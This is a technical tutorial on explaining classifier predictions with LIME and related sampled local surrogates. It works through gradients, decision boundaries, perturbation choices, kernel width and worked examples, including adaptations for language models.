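# Explaining a Classifier's Prediction by Sampling Nearby Inputs and Fitting a Local Linear Model

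## What a local explanation of a classifier is asked to do

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, to a class. Many accurate classifiers, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine the parts of the input in so many steps that nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading the formula. A local explanation is a short account of one decision. It describes how the classifier behaves on inputs close to the one being explained, called the instance, rather than on all possible inputs.

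An analyst can get such an account without seeing inside the classifier. The analyst alters the instance many times, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. This model is a surrogate, whose weights the analyst reads in place of the formula that nobody can read. The best-known such procedure is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that cited it as of January 2025.

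### Scores, labels and boundaries

Most classifiers compute a score for each class before choosing one. The score may be a probability p or the log-odds, log(p/(1-p)), which is 0 when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Log-odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 0.982, and log-odds of 8 to 0.9997. The choice of scale matters when fitting a straight line. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, adds up weighted features to get the log-odds, so it is linear on that scale but follows an S-shaped curve when plotted as a probability.

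The hard label is the class decision without a score. Some systems return nothing else, and *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) defines the black box as a system that takes an instance and returns only a 0 or a 1. LIME's formal definition allows the model's output to be either a probability or a binary indicator.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. It is a line or curve when there are two features and a surface when there are more. The boundary normal at a given point is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. The gradient of the score has one slope for each feature, which is how fast the score rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. As a vector, the gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

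### Why a small region can be nearly linear

A smooth function is approximately linear close to any given point, even when it has thousands of inputs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applies this idea to image classifiers. If the score of a class were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly non-linear, so it has no such weights, but near a particular image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient at that image. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each (*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, 2024).

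A small classifier with two features shows how quickly the approximation wears out. In the data, x1 and x2 are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The log-odds of the positive class are 4(x2 - x1²), so the boundary is the parabola x2 = x1². The instance x0 is the point (1, 2), where the log-odds are 4 and the probability is 0.982. The gradient of the log-odds is (-8x1, 4), which at the instance comes to (-8, 4). Now move a units along x1 and b units along x2. The log-odds become exactly

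4 - 8a + 4b - 4a².

Every term except the last is linear, so the linear description is off by exactly 4a². A step of 0.1 in x1 gives a negligible error of 0.04, but a step of 1 gives an error of 4, which is as large as the score being explained.

The least-squares linear fit to the log-odds over the entire data distribution is 4x2 - 4. It gives x1 a weight of zero because the score falls as x1 moves away from zero in either direction, and the two effects cancel. But at the instance, the slope is steeper in x1 than in x2, so an analyst who trusted the global fit would wrongly discard x1.

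For text and random forests, "nearly linear" needs a looser meaning. A random forest's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and one cannot remove an infinitesimal part of a word. *LIME*, an April 2016 post in which the developers introduced the method, describes a 500-tree forest that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". For one message, the forest's probability of atheism was 0.57, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12 in the surrogate. Deleting both words brought the probability close to 0.31, the value predicted by subtracting their weights, so the effect of deleting whole words from this message was roughly linear.

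Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even in the vicinity of the instance. That vicinity also has to be chosen. *Understanding surrogate explanations* notes that "local" means close under some distance, and that the application or the user determines which distance to use. There is less dispute about what users want from the explanation. *ABLE* (2025) lists fidelity, meaning that the surrogate captures the classifier's behaviour in the immediate vicinity of the instance, and stability, meaning that a little noise in the instance or a new random seed does not change the explanation. Neither requirement specifies which aspect of the classifier's behaviour the surrogate should capture, and people tend to use the same name for two quite different requests.

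### The slope at the instance and the nearest boundary

Someone who asks why a classifier made a decision may want to know which features the score responds to at that instance. For example, an engineer may suspect that the score depends on a patient's ID number. The gradient answers this question by giving the slope of the score with respect to each feature. A rejected loan applicant is more likely to want the smallest change that would have altered the decision, which depends on where the nearest point on the decision boundary is and in what direction.

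For a linear classifier the two requests have one answer. Let the score be w·x + b, with the boundary where it equals zero. The gradient is w at every input. The smallest change that reaches the boundary, by a lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), is

-((w·x + b)/‖w‖²) w,

and its length is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. It runs along w too. One list of weights therefore gives the slopes and also the proportions in which to change the features to flip the label, with only the sign and the length left to work out. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, go further and hold that the boundary normal is the only vector that faithfully explains a linear classifier's decision. (Both answers do depend on units. Recording income in thousands changes its slope, and it changes which boundary point counts as nearest.)

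This agreement fails when the boundary is curved. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) states that the smallest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it at the point where the change ends, but the gradient is computed at the point where the change starts. In the example, the linear formula applied to the gradient (-8, 4) puts the boundary 0.447 away, at (1.4, 1.8). The true log-odds there are -0.64, so the step has gone past the boundary. The nearest boundary point is only 0.39 away, at about (1.37, 1.87). The shortest route changes x1 and x2 in a ratio of about 2.7 to 1 in magnitude, compared with 2 to 1 for the gradient.

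That disagreement is mild enough for an analyst to accept, but it becomes severe if the instance is at (0, 2) under the same classifier. The gradient there is (0, 4), so x1 is irrelevant when judged by slope. Moving straight down along x2 reaches the boundary after 2 units. But the nearest points on the parabola, at about (1.22, 1.5) and (-1.22, 1.5), are each 1.32 units away, and reaching either one mostly means changing x1, the feature with a slope of zero.

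Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the two answers can differ. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the instance, then the gradient at the instance differs from the normal at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. The normal here is the score's gradient at the boundary point, with its length unchanged. In the example λ is 8, which allows a difference of 3.12 for the instance (1, 2); the actual difference is 2.93. The gradient is therefore a good substitute for the boundary normal when the boundary is near or the gradient changes slowly, but the bound gives no such assurance for a confident prediction from a model whose gradient changes quickly.

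The gradient of a ReLU network can misrepresent the decision boundary, because the linear region that contains the instance may contain no piece of that boundary. The gradient is then perpendicular to a surface obtained by extending the region's linear formula beyond the region, where the network no longer follows it. Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The two differed by 8.48 for a standard network trained on ImageNet, and by between 0.41 and 2.25 for three networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so these figures reflect length as well as direction, and it is unclear how much the ranking of pixels would change. The boundary points may also not be the nearest ones, since locating the exact nearest boundary of a piecewise-linear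 model is NP-hard and in practice one searches for it.

The paper that introduced LIME leaves unclear whether the surrogate should approximate the slope of the classifier's output near the instance or a nearby piece of its decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues require that an explanation "correspond to how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted", and their objective has the surrogate match the classifier's output, which suggests a slope. But their introductory sketch shows a dashed line across a plane coloured by the classifier's decision, which looks much more like a piece of boundary. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) assume that a local surrogate should approximate the part of the boundary that matters for the prediction. In their view, sampling around the instance may be the wrong way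 to find it. Much of the later dispute about LIME's accuracy starts from this disagreement over what it should approximate.

### From global surrogates to LIME

Researchers were learning readable models from the outputs of unreadable ones before interest turned to single predictions. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of training data near the bottom of the tree, so TREPAN generates new inputs there and uses the network to label them. It needs only the network's labels, so it would work on other opaque classifiers too. Craven and Shavlik measured each tree's fidelity, the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way. Across four datasets, with at most 15 internal nodes per tree,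 fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records.

These figures are good for a summary of a whole network, but less reassuring for a person trying to understand one decision. At 85.7% agreement, the tree disagrees with the network on about one example in seven, and for those examples the path through the tree explains a decision the network did not make.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains a classifier's prediction for a single instance, x0. Its explanation vector is the gradient, at x0, of the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the absolute value shows by how much. The paper illustrates the advantage over a global ranking of features with a class that fills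 a triangle in the plane. Feature selection over all the data correctly finds both coordinates equally important. But along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, and both contribute only on the hypotenuse and at the corners.

Their main test came from drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs probabilities, to predict whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had generally positive slopes, and all five known to counteract toxicity had negative ones. Epoxides, a group of substructures containing a small oxygen ring, tend to make a molecule mutagenic. Almost all the non-steroids with an epoxide had positive slopes for it, but almost all the steroids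 with one had slopes just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect, so independent knowledge supported the local explanation where it differed from the global one. This is strong evidence that explaining single predictions is worthwhile, although it comes from one classifier and one well-studied family of molecules.

Classifiers that return only hard labels have no useful gradient, so Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth imitation of the classifier and took the gradient of that instead. The imitation estimates the probability of a class at a point from the labels that the classifier gives to surrounding training points, with closer points counting for more. On a task of telling handwritten twos from eights, it disagreed with the original on 2% of test examples. This method already uses a surrogate to answer a local question, but the surrogate has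 to imitate the classifier everywhere.

The gradient also fails to explain predictions at the centre of a cluster, where the probability peaks and the gradient is zero. Second derivatives can show which feature matters there, but not in which direction, and they are also zero where the probability is flat. Baehrens and colleagues named distance to the class border as a subject for future work. Their Gaussian process had another problem at the edge of the training data. Its probability drifts back to 0.5 far from any data, so in a negative area the gradient can point outwards, away from the positive examples. That gradient is correct, but following it is a poor way to reach the other class.

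Part of the trouble with confident predictions comes from the probability scale. In the parabola example, the gradient of the probability at (1, 2) is p(1-p) times the gradient of the log-odds, or about (-0.141, 0.071). It points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient but is nearly 57 times shorter. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this shrinkage by using the network's scores before their conversion to probabilities, but their method needs access to the network's internals to compute the derivative.

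Ribeiro and colleagues objected to the explanation vector because its gradients can be near zero. They added that a model imitating the whole classifier has difficulty staying faithful near any one point. Like TREPAN, LIME queries the classifier, but it fits its surrogate around a single instance and gives nearby samples more weight. It replaces the derivative at a point with an average slope over a region. This slope exists even for a random forest, and its value depends on how large a region the analyst picks.

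## Choosing the output to explain and the units to perturb

Before drawing samples, the analyst must choose which number the surrogate will approximate and which parts of the input to switch on and off. In *bLIMEy* (2019), Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues treat LIME as one of a family of explainers with three modules: an interpretable representation, a sampler, and a simple model fitted to the results. LIME has a default for each, but they argue that the analyst should choose all three to suit the task. Analysts who make different choices can get very different weights for the same classifier and instance without any of them making a mistake.

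### Probability, log-odds or label

LIME's software fits the surrogate to a probability. In the parabola example, the probability's gradient at (1, 2) is so small because the probability has levelled off there, which is called saturation. But a surrogate covers a region, and the probability may be flat in one part of that region and steep in another.

Five queries are enough to show the consequence for a classifier with two features. One query is at the instance, and the other four are at a distance h on either side of it along each feature. Because these points are symmetric, a least-squares linear fit that weights them equally gives each feature a coefficient equal to the difference between the outputs at its two outer points, divided by 2h.

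| Step h | Weights (x1, x2) on log-odds | On probability | On hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (-8, 4) | (-0.16, 0.07) | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (-8, 4) | (-0.73, 0.12) | (-1, 0) |
| 1.2 | (-8, 4) | (-0.42, 0.29) | (-0.42, 0.42) |

The log-odds weights stay the same at every step because the only non-linear term, 4a², has the same value on both sides of the instance and so doesn't affect the fitted slope. Few real classifiers have this symmetry. On the probability scale, x1 looks about twice as important as x2 at the smallest step, six times as important at 0.5, and 1.4 times as important at 1.2. At a step of 0.5, raising x1 crosses the boundary and lowers the probability to 0.27, while neither move along x2 takes it below 0.88. At 1.2, changing either feature can cross the boundary. The probability weights therefore depend on both the classifier's slope and where the boundary lies relative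 to the samples, so an analyst who wants slopes should use log-odds where they are available.

Hard labels are the extreme case. At a step of 0.1, all five labels agree, so both weights are zero and give no information about either feature. Sokol and colleagues therefore require the sampler to produce points from more than one class, or at least points with clearly different probabilities.

A least-squares fit to log-odds treats a gap between 8 and 12 the same as a gap between -2 and 2, but the first changes the probability by 0.0003 and the second by 0.76. Samples with extreme scores can therefore dominate the fit even though nobody would act on the difference between them. If a system rounds its probabilities, a reported 1.00 has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to cap it at an arbitrary value.

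### One class or a contrast between two

With more than two classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. Sokol and colleagues distinguish "Why class A?" from "Why class A and not B?", and a feature can matter for one question but not the other. Suppose a classifier gives wolf, husky and cat a score of 0 each, and turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A long snout then adds 2 to the scores for wolf and husky. The probability of wolf rises from one third to 0.47, so the snout gets a positive weight in an explanation of "wolf". But the log of the ratio between the probabilities of wolf and husky is still 0, so the snout should get a weight of zero in an explanation of "wolf and not husky".

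Explaining the contrast between two classes needs no extra queries. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows that the weights LIME approaches with many samples are linear in the model, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. An analyst who has fitted the log-probabilities of wolf and husky on the same samples can therefore subtract one set of weights from the other. This no longer works if the software first picks a short list of features for each class, since the lists may differ, and the theory doesn't cover that step. With only two classes, it doesn't matter which one the analyst explains, because the weights for one are those for the other with the sign reversed.

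### What it means for a unit to be absent

An explanation can use different units from the classifier's own inputs. A text classifier may convert every word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and an image classifier receives individual pixels. LIME instead describes the instance with a binary vector that has one entry per word or image patch, set to 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is absent. To query the classifier, the software has to turn each altered vector back into a real input, which requires someone to decide what replaces an absent unit.

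An absent numerical feature is often replaced with a typical value, such as its mean. In the parabola example both means are 0. Replacing x1 = 1 with 0 raises the log-odds from 4 to 8, replacing x2 = 2 with 0 lowers them to -4, and replacing both gives 0. A linear surrogate fits all four combinations exactly, with a weight of -4 for the presence of x1 and 8 for the presence of x2. The gradient was (-8, 4), so the ranking of the two features has reversed. Both sets of weights are correct, but the gradient gives the effect of a small change in a feature, while the surrogate's weights give the effect of having this value rather than the mean. The surrogate's weights also depend on the reference value. If "absent" meant x1 = -1, which is as common in the data as x1 = 1, the log-odds would stay at 4 and x1 would get a weight of zero.

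An analyst can also leave numeric features as they are and read each weight as a slope, but the features then need a common scale for their weights to be comparable. LIME's default for tables is to cut each feature into value ranges and record whether a sample falls in the instance's range. Sokol and colleagues point out that a range does not determine a number, whereas a vector of words or patches corresponds to one input. LIME therefore draws the number at random from a clipped normal distribution, which adds noise to the explanation. They also object that Laugel and colleagues, in proposing a more local sampler than LIME's, compared it with a version of LIME that had the ranges switched off. Most people run LIME with the ranges on, so the comparison is little evidence of how LIME performs in normal use.

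To make a word absent from a text, LIME deletes every occurrence of it at once. If "good" appears ten times, all ten share one weight, which can't show that only the one in the last sentence mattered. Deleting a word may also change the values of the words that remain. Many older text classifiers use TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in the document by a measure of its rarity elsewhere, then rescales the document's vector of scores to length 1. If a document contains two words with equal scores, each has the value 0.71 after rescaling. Deleting one raises the other to 1, so the classifier's output reflects both the loss of one word and the increased value of the other.

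### Patches and their fill

LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. Its default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by three colour values and two position values. An absent patch takes on the patch's own mean colour by default, though the user can choose one fixed colour for all. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, work out exactly what this does when the classifier is linear in the pixels. With many samples, the weight of patch j tends to

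sum over the pixels u in patch j of λ_u (ξ_u - r_u),

where λ_u is the classifier's coefficient for pixel u, ξ_u is the pixel's value and r_u is the value that replaces it.

If a plain patch has 100 pixels, all with brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier's coefficient is 0.01 for each pixel, the patch gets a weight of 0.8 with a black fill and -0.2 with a white fill. With the default mean-colour fill, its weight is zero because the fill is identical to the original, so replacing the patch doesn't change the image. An analyst could therefore call the same patch evidence for the class, evidence against it, or irrelevant, depending on the fill. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch that closely resembles its fill can get almost no weight even though it is important for the prediction.

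Grey blocks also make photographs look unnatural. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) raises this objection to LIME and proposes LIME-G, which replaces the grey with content synthesised by a generative model and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. The altered images are then closer to those the classifier might receive in practice, but the weights also depend on what the generator fills in, and the generator is a second model that nobody can interpret.

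The outlines of the patches also affect the explanation. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation works badly when the image is noisy or one object partly covers another. Noise changes the sizes of the patches and hence the areas that LIME marks as relevant. The paper proposes letting the user outline the object of interest, such as a skin lesion, before an algorithm divides it further. A doctor can recognise the resulting patches, but the doctor's expectations then influence the explanation before the classifier is queried.

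Patches cannot explain some behaviour, however carefully one draws them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". The tint belongs to the whole image, so no set of patches accounts for the prediction. If the model responded to the average tint, the formula above would weight each patch in proportion to its area, and the explanation would just rank patches by size. With the default fill, even that ranking would disappear, because each patch would be replaced by its mean colour, which is also sepia. A single on/off unit for the tint of the whole image would explain the prediction, but the analyst would have to suspect the tint before running the explanation.

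### What the theory shows about words and patches

For images, LIME randomly keeps or fills each patch with equal probability and, by default, queries the classifier on 1,000 altered images. It weights each altered image less the further it is from the original, at a rate set by the kernel width ν. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when ν is large, a patch's coefficient in the fitted linear model approaches the average output with the patch shown minus the average output with it filled, where the other patches vary at random.

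They apply the result to a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spreads over p patches and the fill is black, each of those patches gets 1/2^(p-1), so two patches get 1/2 each and three get 1/4 each. The weights identify the right patches, but their sizes depend on the segmentation. Even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second patch, the first patch's weight drops from 1 to 1/2. Similarly, in the sepia case, if "retro" required all 60 patches to keep their tint, a grey fill could give each a weight of only 1/2^59.

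Mardaoui and Garreau obtain similar results for text. To alter a document, LIME randomly picks how many words to delete and then which ones, and it creates 5,000 altered documents by default. If the model only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. For a linear model on TF-IDF values, a word's weight is close to 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value, provided ν is large and no single word dominates the document. The factor exceeds 1 partly because of the rescaling described earlier. In 100 runs on a document of 29 distinct words, the formula matched LIME's output well even at the default ν of 0.25, which is not large.

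They also tested a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". All three words received clearly larger weights than the other words, and "food", which the tree checks first, received the largest. But a reader who sees only the weights cannot tell that "about" has no effect without "everything". In another example, the weight of "came" was negative for ν near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so correct behaviour on simple models is not enough to establish how to interpret a weight from a complicated one.

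The guarantees behind these formulas are weak at realistic settings. For images, the number of samples the theorem requires grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10^27 at the default ν of 0.25. This bound is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments 1,000 samples gave weights close to the predicted ones. The evidence that the default settings are adequate therefore comes from those experiments, not from the theorem.

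Switching whole patches on and off still works where a confident network's gradient is near zero, because filling half the patches moves the input well out of the flat region. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with a version of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the original image to the fully filled one, multiplies it by the change in each pixel, and sums the results over each patch. For each of 1,000 small images, they took the five highest-ranked patches under each method and divided the number in common by the number of distinct patches. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. For three large networks on full-size photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. The two methods therefore agree much less on the kinds of networks people want to explain, although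 the patches they chose tended to lie close together.

### Classifying and answering from long text

A language model that answers a question returns text, so there is no class probability for the linear model to fit. Its input may also contain a hundred sentences, and each query can be slow or cost money. Several groups have adapted the sampled surrogate to this setting by changing which output it explains and which units of the input are perturbed.

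In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) look for the parts of a supplied document that led a model to produce a given statement. They delete sentences from the document and compute the probability that the model would generate its original response from the shortened version. They fit the surrogate to the log-odds of this probability, reasoning that regression suits an unbounded number better than one between 0 and 1.

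The practical reason for using log-odds here is that a response's probability can be so close to zero that even a large relative drop is tiny in absolute terms. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so 50 tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.005. If deleting a sentence makes the response ten times less likely, the probability falls by less than 0.005, while the log-odds fall by 2.3.

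In one ContextCite example, the document has 98 sentences and the surrogate is fitted with only 32 queries. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 weights from 32 observations, so ContextCite uses the lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell after they deleted the top-ranked sentences, and how well the weights predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients, text similarity and the deletion of one sentence at a time. When they planted malicious instructions in the document and the attack succeeded, ContextCite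 ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Many commercial systems return no probabilities, so MExGen, the framework in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), measures how similar the text the model generates for each altered input is to its original output. It offers several similarity scores, including BERTScore, which compares texts using the internal representations of another language model. To save queries, MExGen first weights whole sentences, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, also limits how many units may change at once.

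One test removed the text each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and averaged the resulting change in the output. On news summaries by a small model, C-LIME scored 14.7, compared with 10.7 for PartitionSHAP, a method based on Shapley values. With the larger Flan-UL2, the scores were 21.3 and 20.0. C-LIME led PartitionSHAP in all five pairings of model and dataset, though often narrowly.

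The best output to explain depended on the method of evaluation. In automated tests, explanations based on log-probability held up best across different scoring methods. But in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people judged the BERTScore explanations to be faithful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that text-only access may therefore sometimes be no disadvantage. The result could equally mean that people favour explanations that highlight text resembling the summary, and the researchers acknowledge that the survey measured perception rather than fidelity.

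All these surrogates add up one weight per unit, which fails when units work in combination. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Imagine that a sentiment model scores it 2 with both "never" and "fails" present, -2 with either one alone, and 2 with neither. The best linear fit gives both words a weight of zero and explains none of the variation. SPEX adds terms for groups of units: each group has a coefficient, which counts as positive if an even number of its members are present and negative if an odd number are. A single coefficient of 2 for the pair reproduces all four scores. (Using whole sentences as units would also hide the problem, since the phrase would come and go as one piece.)

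There are too many possible groups to test them all, so SPEX assumes that only a few matter and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which units to mask and to find the important groups. It handles inputs of about 1,000 units and, on long inputs, reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that assign one weight to each unit. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the top group of three contained exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) cautions that such matches cannot confirm that the sentences work in combination, because the annotators only listed them individually, and that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets.

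The greater obstacle is the number of queries SPEX needs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put it at about 20,000 for 100 units. They observed that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too, and that boosted decision trees learn this pattern well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the model's outputs and then extracts the group coefficients from them. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries and was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso on average. With the same number of queries as ProxySPEX, SPEX did not beat the lasso at finding influential features on three of the four datasets. A plain linear surrogate can therefore be the better choice when queries are limited, even where interactions exist.

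| Source | Units and replacement | Output the surrogate fits | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Sentences, deleted | Log-odds of the original response | 32 to 256 |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Sentences, then phrases or words; masked or rewritten | Log-probability of the original output, or similarity to it | A fixed multiple of the units, such as 10 |
| Kang and colleagues | Words, sentences or image patches; masked | Class score, or log-likelihood of the original output | About 20,000 for 100 units |
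| Butler and colleagues | Words, sentences or image patches; masked | Class score, likelihood of the original output, or an image-text matching loss | About 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units |

The reported fidelity of these methods also depends on which altered texts count as nearby. ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX all measure how well the surrogate predicts the effect of random deletions or masks. If each of 98 sentences has a 50% chance of being kept, a sample usually lacks between 40 and 58 of them. Predicting the model's behaviour on such samples is difficult, but most of them are very different from the document the user supplied. C-LIME limits the number of altered units, which keeps its samples much closer to the original.

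## Sampling around the instance and fitting the weighted model

Once the analyst has chosen an output to explain and the units to switch on and off, LIME needs only a set of altered inputs and a weighted regression. Ribeiro and colleagues give the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. The released Python library follows the same outline but samples, measures distance and fits the surrogate differently.

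### The procedure in the 2016 paper

In the interpretable representation the instance x0 is a vector of ones, because every word or patch is present. LIME then takes these steps:

1. Draw N altered vectors. For each one, pick at random how many units to keep, and then which ones. The rest become zeros.
2. Turn each vector back into a real input and record the classifier's score for it.
3. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance from the instance.
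4. Select at most K units to appear in the explanation.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded scores by weighted least squares, using only the selected units.
6. Report the K weights, with an estimate of how well the model fits.

For the sentence "I hate this movie", the April 2016 post *LIME* gives "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate" as examples of altered versions. A sentiment classifier's output will probably change a lot when "hate" is removed and hardly at all with the other deletions, so the linear model should give only "hate" a large weight.

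Formally, the explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = sum over the samples of π(z) (f(z) - g(z'))².

Here z' is a sample's vector of zeros and ones, z is the real input built from it, f(z) is the classifier's score, and g(z') is the surrogate's output. The sample's weight is π(z), so an error of 0.2 on a sample of weight 1 adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.4 on a sample of weight 0.25. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses K units or fewer and to infinity otherwise, so K strictly limits the explanation's length.

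The weight comes from a kernel, a function that turns distance into closeness. With D for the distance between the sample and the instance, the library's kernel is

π(z) = exp(-D²/(2ν²)).

The 2016 paper uses exp(-D²/σ²), without the factor 2. The library's code takes the square root of the paper's formula, which halves the exponent. To match the paper's formula with width σ, an analyst therefore has to enter σ/√2 in the library.

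Finding the best K units exactly would mean comparing every possible selection, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 units from 100. The paper instead uses a shortcut called K-LASSO. The lasso's penalty starts out so large that every weight is zero, and as the penalty is reduced, units enter the model one after another. LIME keeps the first K units and refits their weights by least squares without the penalty, since the lasso shrinks the weights of the units it keeps.

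The time needed to explain a prediction depends mainly on the classifier and the number of samples. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Inception, Google's image network, took about 10 minutes.

### A two-word text worked by hand

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the text "not good". This text has only four versions to query, so we can do the whole fit on paper. Let each version appear once in the perturbation sample, and let the distance be the straight-line distance between the vectors. That distance is 1 when one word is missing and √2 when both are. If a = exp(-1/(2ν²)), the weights are as follows.

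| Text | Positive score | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 | 1 |
| good | 0.9 | a |
| not | 0.3 | a |
| (empty) | 0.5 | a² |

Each missing word multiplies a text's weight by the factor a, whether or not the other word is present. The presence of one word is therefore uncorrelated with the presence of the other in the weighted sample, so the coefficient that least squares gives "good" is the effect of adding "good", averaged over the texts with and without "not".

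Adding "good" next to "not" lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, an effect of -0.2. Adding it to the empty text raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of 0.4. The two texts that contain "not" carry a share q = 1/(1+a) of the total weight, so

weight of "good" = -0.2q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 - 0.6q.

For "not", the effect is -0.8 when "good" is present and -0.2 when it is absent, which gives

weight of "not" = -0.8q - 0.2(1-q) = -0.2 - 0.6q.

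The intercept, the surrogate's output for the empty text, is 0.5 + 0.6q². A wide kernel weights all four texts equally, with a = 1 and q = 1/2. As the kernel narrows, a falls towards 0 and q rises towards 1.

| Kernel width ν | a | q | "good" | "not" | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (unweighted) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | -0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | -0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.9 | -0.14 | -0.74 | 0.95 |
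| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | -0.2 | -0.8 | 1 |

The weight of "good" changes sign at q = 2/3. With the same classifier, text and four queries, an analyst using a wide kernel would report that "good" pushed the prediction slightly towards positive, while one using a narrow kernel would report that it pushed towards negative. The missing factor of 2 alone can change the sign. At a width of 1, the library's kernel gives "good" a weight of 0.03, while the paper's formula gives -0.04.

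Neither analyst has made an error, because "good" does raise the score of an empty text and does lower the score of a text that contains "not". The trouble is that a linear surrogate has only one number for "good". An exact formula for the classifier needs a further term:

score = 0.5 + 0.4 good - 0.2 not - 0.6 (good × not),

where each word stands for 1 if present and 0 if absent. The product is the interaction between the two words, and no choice of two weights and an intercept can reproduce it. The unweighted fit misses all four scores by 0.15. In the very local limit, the surrogate matches the three texts that contain at least one word, but it gives the empty text a score of 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. More samples would not help, since there are no other texts to try. The analyst could add a weight for the pair, as SPEX does, or choose a width and accept the average that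 comes with it. How to choose that width is a problem of its own.

### What weighted R² measures

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbation sample and showing the estimate to the user. The library's estimate is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 - [sum of π(z)(f(z) - g(z'))²] / [sum of π(z)(f(z) - f̄)²],

where f̄ is the weighted average of the scores. It equals 1 if the surrogate reproduces every score exactly, and 0 if the surrogate does no better than predicting the average each time.

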